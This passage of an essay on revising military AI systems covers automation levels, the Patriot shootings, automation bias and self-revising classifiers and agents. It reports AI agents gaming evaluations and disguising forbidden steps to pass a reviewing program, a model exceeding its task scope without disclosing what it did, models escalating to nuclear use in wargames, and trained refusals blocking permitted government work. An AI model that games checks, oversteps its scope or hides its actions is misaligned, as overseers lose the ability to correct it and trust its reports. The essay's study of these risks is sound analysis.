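Intent can change abruptly, as when a ceasefire reverses the aim. Mathematically, a sudden step contains high frequencies as well as low ones, so a filter that dampened all fast changes would also delay the system's response to the ceasefire. If the system moved a tenth of the remaining distance from its old priority to the new one every ten minutes, the old priority would still have 53 percent of its weight an hour later.

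Even if Annett and Giordano's weights respond to context, as they could reply, a person or a program still has to recognise the new context and change the weights, which is the revision problem again. They count configuring constraints and transition conditions as part of command, but don't specify who may change them during an operation or how quickly. Their article is a sketch, with no experiment or worked example, and it uses *S* for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in a caption.

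Commanders also leave things out of their orders. For example, a commander who tells the software to stop military trucks heading for the front may not think of the same trucks returning full of wounded soldiers.

Putting an expiry time on a weapon's authority would limit the damage from outdated orders. According to Work, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires them to be designed to complete an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or request further human input. A drone with two hours' authority that loses its radio link can act on outdated orders for two hours at most. Shorter limits are safer but need more renewals. With 40 drones, a two-hour limit means 20 renewals an hour, and a 15-minute limit means 160. At that rate, the commander is again approving requests she has no time to consider.

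### When a private firm supplies the model

A commander can revise only the settings she controls. A company that supplies a model may prohibit some uses in its contract or train the model to refuse certain requests. Later updates can change what the model refuses.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, went to court over such limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the background from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security users but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the language in February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and three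 days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon says it can't depend on a supplier that prohibits work it needs done. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that evidence in the case included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Even so, CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war after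 the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic disputes that it is a security risk. It argued that the law required a finding of malice, which Hegseth never made, and that he was punishing the company for its public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic later resolved the refusals cited in court.

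Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split as a result. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that defines risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

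On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force until the court rules.

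The two rulings concern procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle who should set the limits. A government answers to voters and courts for its use of force in a way that a company does not. A veto over each new aim would give the company an approval step in the revision process. But the company may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and a lawful use can still be unwise.

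A limit written into a contract is easier to plan around than a refusal trained into the model. A commander can read the contract before the war and buy another product for the work it excludes, but she may discover a trained refusal only in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon's worry about lives is therefore a more persuasive objection to unpredictable refusals than to the two written prohibitions.

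An "any lawful use" clause would remove the written limits on a model's use, but the limits trained into the model would remain until somebody retrained it. The Pentagon could insist on a frozen copy that no supplier could alter, but it would then have to do without the supplier's updates when the enemy or the terrain changed. To get updates without letting the supplier set the limits, the Pentagon would need the contractual right to retrain the model, and its own staff and data to do it.

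## Changing which tasks people and machines do

The valley unit's rule that alerts above 0.95 go straight to the targeting officer changed only how tasks were divided between people and the machine. A revision like this needs no engineer or test frames, and it takes effect as soon as people hear the order. It is also easy to forget, because the software may keep no record that another person used to look at those alerts first.

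### Four functions and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the usual vocabulary for describing who does what. They split a job into four functions and point out that designers can automate each one to a different degree. Applied to the valley team, the scheme looks like this:

| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A pilot steers the drone and its camera | Software chooses where the drones fly |
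| Analysing information | An analyst watches the video | The classifier scores every vehicle and passes on the high scores |
| Selecting an action | The commander weighs options from her staff | Software recommends one strike |
| Carrying out the action | A crew aims and fires | The weapon guides itself after launch |

A ten-level scale grades how much of a decision the computer takes over. At level 1 it gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up, it acts by itself and tells people less at each higher level about what it has done.

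Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator is busy. If she is on the radio when a recommendation arrives, the strike goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's table sorts whole tasks by their data and judgment, while this scheme divides a single task into parts. The rule about alerts above 0.95 automated more of the analysis and left the decision to the commander, but it also changed the targeting officer's work. He now has to remember which alerts an analyst has confirmed, and he may have to check the rest himself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination.

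Automating one task can also affect how well people do another that stays manual. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they had to track, monitor and hit targets. The computer helped only with targeting. In one condition it found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon, and in another it did all the targeting. Pilots always did the tracking by hand, but they made larger tracking errors when they also did all the targeting by hand.

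The levels-of-automation scheme is better at describing how people and machines divide work than at predicting how well that division will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning question its predictive value and doubt that it is much use for designing or operating highly automated systems. If a commander moves her team from level 5 to level 6, someone has to test the effect because she can't look it up in the scheme.

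### Who moves the tasks

Designers have traditionally fixed the type and level of automation in advance. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems with efficiency, performance and safety to this practice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the alternative, flexible autonomy, in which the level can change during use. The automation is called adaptive if the machine determines when the level changes, and adaptable if a person does.

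An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists five kinds: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator's thinking, and mixtures of these. With a critical-event trigger, an aircraft might switch on all its defences when an enemy begins an attack run. Such a trigger works only if someone foresaw the event, which is a serious limitation against an enemy who adapts. Performance triggers don't depend on a list of events, so most of the drone experiments below use them.

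An adaptive system changes how tasks are divided between people and the machine without anyone approving each change as it happens. People still choose what triggers a change, which tasks may move and what limits apply, so the arrangement can work as a pre-approved range of changes. Its wisdom depends on whether the machine moves tasks at the right moments.

### Experiments in which the machine decides

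Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive automation on 16 young adults. Each completed twelve five-minute missions with an unmanned aircraft and a ground robot. They had to identify targets from the air, steer the robot past obstacles, answer radio calls and report when an icon moved on a map.

In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then. Results after the halfway point were as follows, except that the workload rating covers the whole mission:

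| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, on a scale up to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly helped. People noticed more icon movements and had a lower workload with the adaptive version than with the static one, but the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. The paper reports a 54 percent adaptive gain in noticing movements, but an increase from 42.9 to 57.8 is only 35 percent.

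A bigger problem is that the two conditions were almost the same. Nearly everyone fell below the 50 percent mark, so the software began helping in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones. Better timing is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in results. The experiment is good evidence that help with one task frees attention for others, but it offers little support for letting a machine decide when to help.

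*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which one person supervised several simulated drones. In one experiment, the software changed the level of automation for analysing images according to how well the operator did on five kinds of task. Performance on image analysis and other tasks was better than with a fixed level, and participants preferred the changing level.

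But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun explain that people performed better with more help, which made the criteria for removing that help harder to meet. Operators therefore tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. The researchers then relaxed the criteria for lowering the level. This kept operators more involved and still improved their speed and accuracy on image analysis.

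They also tested whether it mattered what triggered a change of level. The level changed with performance for one group and on a timetable for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance. The 24 participants were too few to show that the two methods are equally good, but the result leaves open the possibility that any change of level simply makes people more alert.

In war, a performance trigger could also make a bad situation worse. Suppose the enemy puts decoys on the valley road and the classifier floods the analyst with false alarms. She falls behind. The adaptive software detects the drop in her performance and gives more of her work to the classifier, which is the part that has failed. The trigger correctly detects that she is overloaded, but it cannot identify whether the cause is fatigue, heavier traffic or a bad model. Before moving any work, the software would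 need a separate check on the classifier, such as a daily random sample with true labels.

### Experiments in which the operator decides

Ruff and Calhoun also report a direct comparison between adaptive automation, in which software chose the level of automation for image analysis, and adaptable automation, in which participants could change it whenever they liked. Neither was better overall. With adaptable automation, participants were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display, perhaps because choosing the level kept them alert, but they took slightly longer to analyse the images because managing the level added work.

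The choices depended partly on personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. Two officers on the same shift might therefore switch the valley team between consent and veto for reasons unrelated to the enemy. A commander could prevent that by setting a maximum level for her staff.

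More choice does not always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose how much information an automated system showed them about how it worked. People used the automation more accurately when they had more information, but choosing the amount themselves brought no further gain over a fixed setting. The study gave people a choice over what they saw rather than which tasks they did, so it bears only indirectly on the drone results.

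Any flexible system, whoever controls it, can also leave people unsure who is doing what. In Ruff and Calhoun's experiments, operators assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They worked faster when both steps had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. When the levels differed, operators sometimes made mode errors, meaning they acted on a false belief about what the software was doing. A commander who adjusts the level of automation for every task may therefore cause confusion that outweighs the benefits.

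The broader evidence is more favorable to adaptive automation. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 in industrial settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when the trigger was an event or the operator's state, and when people could see the change and quickly override it. The risks came from performance triggers that were opaque or badly timed. The drone experiments also used performance triggers, so they may carry similar risks, although participants in the 2009 experiment heard and saw a message before the software took over.

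This evidence doesn't establish who should reassign tasks between people and machines in combat. The drone experiments used small groups in simulations, and some missions lasted only minutes. They do suggest letting software propose or make small shifts in workload, visibly and within limits, while a person decides whether the machine is still fit for its share of the work.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

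Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and it can fire automatically or with the crew's approval. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

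The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types found worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria, and its electronic identification signal was not working.

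The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery lacked its own communications equipment, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They could have held their fire, but they could not have narrowed the software's criteria in that minute. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

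A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the enemy launched nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would make about four such mistakes for nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

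The F/A-18 case also seems to have involved a mode error. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile and had the launchers readied. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army Research Laboratory, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the problem went beyond the software. Automation had turned crews from controllers into monitors, a role that people perform badly, and drills had not given them the expertise to tell when the system was wrong. In his view, returning the final decision to a crew achieves little unless the crew is also trained to make it.

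A revised division of tasks should therefore specify what the new decision-maker will know and how long they will have to decide, as well as who they are. Otherwise, van Diggelen and colleagues warn, that person may simply take the blame for a fault in the system's design.

### Automation bias and lost skill

People are supposed to notice when a division of work no longer suits the conditions, but the division itself can make them worse at noticing. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) warns that automation bias can lead people to trust a system despite contradictory evidence. Ruff and Calhoun saw a similar effect in their simulation. Participants working with a high level of automation missed an error in a drone's route after a run of reliable trials. When they did more of the work themselves, the software's reliability affected them less.

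In one of the largest recent experiments on the subject, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Kahn and Michael Horowitz asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The participants came from the general public, so the results can't show how often a trained crew would make this mistake, but they suggest that a short introductory course on AI could do more harm than good.

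Skill changes more slowly than attention and is harder to restore. Pfaff warns that reliance on AI can erode cognitive skills in particular, to the point where people can't regain them when they need them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, supports part of this. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

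If analysts lose skill in the same way, the 0.95 rule will become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. After six months of seeing only the lower-scoring alerts, an analyst may no longer recognize the classifier's confident mistakes. The head of the cell can still cancel the rule in a minute, but that won't restore the analyst's lost skill.

However, giving work back to people is not always safer. Kahn gives the example of an F/A-18 launching from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and the Navy's manual instructs the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely, because corrections by the pilot make a crash more likely.

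A little arithmetic shows when a human check helps. Let *e* be the share of alerts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong alerts that the analyst catches, and *o* the share of correct alerts that she dismisses by mistake. If both mistakes are equally bad, her check reduces the total when:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*, or *e* > *o* / (*c* + *o*)

If she catches 60 percent of wrong alerts and dismisses 2 percent of correct ones, her check is worthwhile when more than about 3 percent of alerts are wrong. If passing on a wrong alert is ten times as bad as dismissing a correct one, the figure falls to about 0.3 percent. With equal costs and invented error rates, 1,000 alerts might turn out as follows:

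| Situation | Wrong alerts | Share she catches | Mistakes without her | Mistakes with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software as first fielded | 100 | 60% | 100 | 58 |
| Software improves | 20 | 60% | 20 | 28 |
| Enemy adapts and she is alert | 300 | 60% | 300 | 134 |
| Enemy adapts and she has stopped looking closely | 300 | 10% | 300 | 284 |

On these figures, removing the check is the right decision when the software improves. But when the enemy adapts, the unit needs her to check alerts again, and by then she may catch few of the errors. To preserve her skill, a unit could reasonably keep her checking some alerts while the software performs well, even if this adds a few mistakes.

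### Checking whether the division still works

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the practices behind the advice of the US National Security Commission on AI, which gave Congress its final report in March 2021. It recommends that agencies define when a task should pass from machine to person and back, and include checks that "continually evaluate whether distribution of tasks is working". Agencies should assign each human function to a specific person and revisit that assignment as the model and the staff's expertise change. The paper also recommends measuring how well people and machines perform together, having a second expert examine some of their cases, and giving operators refresher training when developers revise a model with new data.

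This advice fits the evidence. Someone who tested only the classifier would miss the difference between the last two rows of the table, because the software makes 300 mistakes in both. Horvitz and colleagues also warn that people may freeze during an unexpected handover and that agencies should not rely on a human in the loop as a failsafe without justification. A check that ends with the software suddenly returning all the work to the analyst would go against both warnings.

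The advice leaves the hardest details to each agency, including what to measure and how often. The valley unit could plant known false alerts among the real ones and count how many the analyst dismisses, as long as software removed any she missed before they reached the targeting officer. Planting 20 a week would add little to the 1,300 or so alerts the unit already receives. If her catch rate fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, she would catch about two of the 20 instead of twelve, and the unit would notice within a week. But to have a good chance of detecting a decline from 60 to 40 percent, the unit would need about 100 planted alerts from before the decline and 100 from after it, which would take five weeks each.

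Planted alerts also resemble mistakes that somebody already knows about. An analyst might catch all of them and still miss a new kind of decoy, so the unit would also need a second person to look at real cases.

Pfaff expects commanders and their staffs to decide which functions to delegate and which judgments to keep. But a commander who removed a check to save time has an incentive to believe that the change is working, and her own screen may not show that the new division of tasks has failed. The results of the planted alerts should therefore also go to someone outside the cell who did not make the rule and has the authority to suspend it.

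## Letting the system revise itself

So far, each safeguard in the valley unit has relied on a person to compare two models, read the results of the planted alerts or refuse a release. This takes time. In the snow, the old classifier found 60 of 200 test trucks and the retrained one found 170. If 50 military trucks use the road each day, the unit misses about 28 more of them each day it waits for someone to approve the retrained classifier.

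### The case against requiring a person

Waiting for approval can do harm, because the old version keeps running while the commander considers the new one, and nobody has to sign to accept responsibility for that harm. If the old version were the one that flagged ambulances, requiring approval would keep it in use, even though the requirement is meant to protect people.

The person who approves revisions may also add little. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two did better alone. An army therefore can't assume that a reviewer improves the result, although an average like this can't show that people are bad at approving new versions of a classifier.

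Human judgment can still guide revisions without a final human approval. Once the commander has set a ratio for weighing missed trucks against flagged ambulances, software can apply it to every new version, at any hour and in the same way each time. An officer approving the fortieth version of the month may be less consistent.

On this view, people should set the standard and let machines do the revising. That is persuasive wherever someone can write the standard down and test against it. What people have to fix beforehand depends on how much the system may change:

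| Design | What changes without fresh approval | What people fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining triggered by a monitor | The model, one version at a time | The alarm limit, the source of labels, the test frames and the pass marks |
| Online learning | The model's parameters, while it is in use | The starting model, which feedback counts as a label, the size of each step and the total change allowed |
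| AI agents | The data, the training method and the code | The failure to correct, the tests, the forbidden shortcuts and the computing budget |

### Retraining triggered by a monitor

In the simplest design, an alarm from a drift detector starts the retraining cycle. Software gathers recent labelled frames, trains a candidate, runs the candidate and the current version on the test frames, and installs the candidate if it passes. If results then get worse, the software reinstalls the old version.

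The pass marks are the weak point. If overall accuracy had been the only pass mark, the software would have released the winter model even though it flagged ambulances.

A separate rule for ambulances might not be enough. Suppose the software rejects a new model only if its 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy on at least one type of vehicle lies entirely below the old model's. The old model correctly left 19 of 20 ambulances unflagged, which gives an interval of about 76 to 99 percent, and the new model left 13 unflagged, which gives about 43 to 82 percent. The intervals overlap, so the software releases the new model. With the same error rates and 100 ambulances, the intervals would not overlap and the software would reject the new model.

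An officer who saw seven flagged ambulances would probably stop the release without calculating anything. She could have written a stricter rule beforehand only if she had thought of ambulances.

### Online learning in the field

With online learning, the system has no separate candidate to test. Each time it receives a label *y* for an input *x*, it adjusts its parameters *θ* slightly:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*∇ℓ(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*ₜ)

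Here ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the system steps in the opposite direction, and *η* sets the size of that step. A larger *η* lets the system adapt faster to new camouflage, but a mistaken label also changes it more.

In a system that revises itself, the tired analyst who dismissed alerts on tarpaulin-covered trucks could stop those alerts with three clicks. If each dismissal lowered the score for similar vehicles by 5 percent, three would take the trucks from 0.9 to 0.77, below the threshold of 0.8. She would no longer see them, so she could not correct the mistake. Annett and Giordano warn that without continuous validation, a decision process can become self-referential and reinforce its own assumptions.

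A commander could limit how far any score may fall below that of the released version. A limit of 0.05 would keep the score for trucks from falling below 0.85, so the alerts would continue, but it would also slow the system's response to a real change. Online learning also makes testing harder. If 40 drones each learn from what they see, the unit soon has 40 different models that no one has tested.

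In working papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2022, China listed "evolution" among five basic characteristics of the weapons that concern it. Evolution here means that a device learns autonomously from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect. In the 2022 paper, China used the five characteristics to describe unacceptable weapons, and accepted weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

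The other four characteristics are lethality, full autonomy throughout a task, no way to stop the weapon, and indiscriminate effects. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, China's category is very narrow, because a weapon that learns but can be switched off falls outside it.

In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. This could cover a weapon that never learns but that nobody can explain, and it might allow one that learns within tight limits if its users could still predict what it would do. The Pentagon's directive has a retesting rule but doesn't prohibit learning.

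An army could avoid most of these objections by collecting feedback in the field and updating the model only between missions, after a test. This would be triggered retraining instead of online learning, and the model would adapt more slowly.

### AI agents that write and test the change

AI agents are programs built on language models that can search for information, write code and run experiments. In the valley, an agent might find that the classifier misses trucks under white tarpaulins, generate suitable images, change the training method and test the result. The evidence below that agents can do revision work comes from non-military AI research.

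In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures of language models, such as deceiving users or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with the company. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A second program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, got a score from a separate evaluator that kept the test questions hidden, and tried again.

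The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. The valley's winter classifier would score zero because, although it achieved 79 percent of the possible improvement in snow, it found fewer trucks than before on bare ground. A unit that won't see bare ground until spring might gladly accept that loss. The people who chose the formula therefore decided which trade-offs an agent may make.

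On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

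Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it looks better than it is.

The experiment measured how well agents can write and test a correction, but people had already diagnosed the failure and built the tests. When agents worked on a single test, their gains did not generalise. A new kind of failure may have no test, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents then have nothing to improve against. An army will often lack such a test just after the enemy changes its methods.

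The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewing program. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. At the same rate, an agent that made 40 attempts a night would cheat in about one of them.

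Honest mistakes may be harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. They attribute this risk to tasks that are loosely defined and hard to supervise. Choosing an objective is much less clearly defined and much harder to supervise than finding trucks in snow.

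Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI research is quickly becoming more automated. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

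Anthropic is reporting on itself, and it used its own model to measure the automation. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude then analyzed how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

Outside researchers have questioned earlier evidence of this kind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warned that existing data might not reflect automation in real work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Both criticisms are reasons to want an independent check of the September index, although neither is about the index itself.

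Human supervision was also limited. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. An army with thousands of agents revising its models would probably need similar filters, so its officers would see only the cases that software selected.

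### Handing over the objective

An agent allowed to change its own objective must choose well between aims, which is a different skill from raising a score. Two studies from 2026 in which language models made strategic choices provide indirect evidence about this skill.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one action and take another. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession, even when it was losing.

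GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Testers could similarly misjudge a system that revises its own objectives if they never put it under the pressure it later faces.

The study is small, and Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but only because the game randomly escalated the model's already extreme choices. The study had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

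In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nuclear use itself was rare, at 1.9 percent for the model that chose it most.

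The models were often inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. Some of this variation came from the researchers' choice of a setting that leaves the models' output partly random. But the models also differed in their tendencies, and the difference was statistically significant in 27 of 28 pairings. An army that replaced one supplier's model with another's might therefore change how readily its software recommends escalation, even if the stated objective stayed the same.

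Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against, so their results can't show which model chose best. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Still, in both studies the models' choices shifted with features of the situation or the question, which is a poor basis for letting a model set its own aims.

A newer model is not necessarily better at staying within its instructions. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model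 tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, and did not always disclose what it had done.

The same version had become better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to giving up early, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier one to establish stronger safeguards.

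The episode doesn't prove that a person had to make the final decision, because software could have rejected GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had set a pass mark for staying in scope. But someone would first have had to decide how much persistence to give up for obedience, and a model that tends to exceed its authority is a bad candidate for making that decision.

### Whether human judgment can be eliminated

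Li and colleagues call human judgment "an ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes, which is a stronger claim than that machines choose badly. Their paper is not about weapons. The claim could be a fact about present machines, a point about authority or a matter of definition, and their arguments include some of each.

Li and colleagues begin with what a system can determine from its own records. Suppose two situations leave identical records, but the system is still serving its authorised goal in only one of them. A monitor that uses only those records must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one. The noon ceasefire in the valley is an example. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the monitor needs outside information, and Li and colleagues accept that sensors and software can provide it.

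They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will keep its goal forever. Nobody has shown that people can do this either. An army only needs reasonable confidence that one classifier will keep its goal for the next few weeks.

For that purpose, Li and colleagues calculate how often outside checks are necessary. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. To keep this above a target *τ*, the longest permissible gap between checks is:

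*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the valley classifier retrains every night and the unit wants at least a 90 percent chance that every update since the last check was sound. If 99 percent of updates are sound, the unit can go ten nights between checks. At 99.9 percent, it can go 105. Present machines therefore need frequent checks, but that need shrinks as they improve. It could grow again overnight if the enemy changed its methods and *p* fell.

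The argument from authority doesn't depend on how good the machines are. Li and colleagues say that only a "principal", the person or institution with authority over a goal, may set or change it. A lieutenant who rewrites the general's plan without permission has exceeded his authority even if his plan is better, and the same would apply to software. Engineers could still build a weapon that chose its own aims, so this is a claim about what people ought to preserve, not about what is possible. Li and colleagues say society must judge who the principal should be.

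Part of the claim is true by definition. It covers only systems that serve human purposes, and Li and colleagues say the authority for those purposes comes from people or institutions. The claim would not cover a weapon that pursued aims nobody had authorised, so such a weapon could not be a counterexample.

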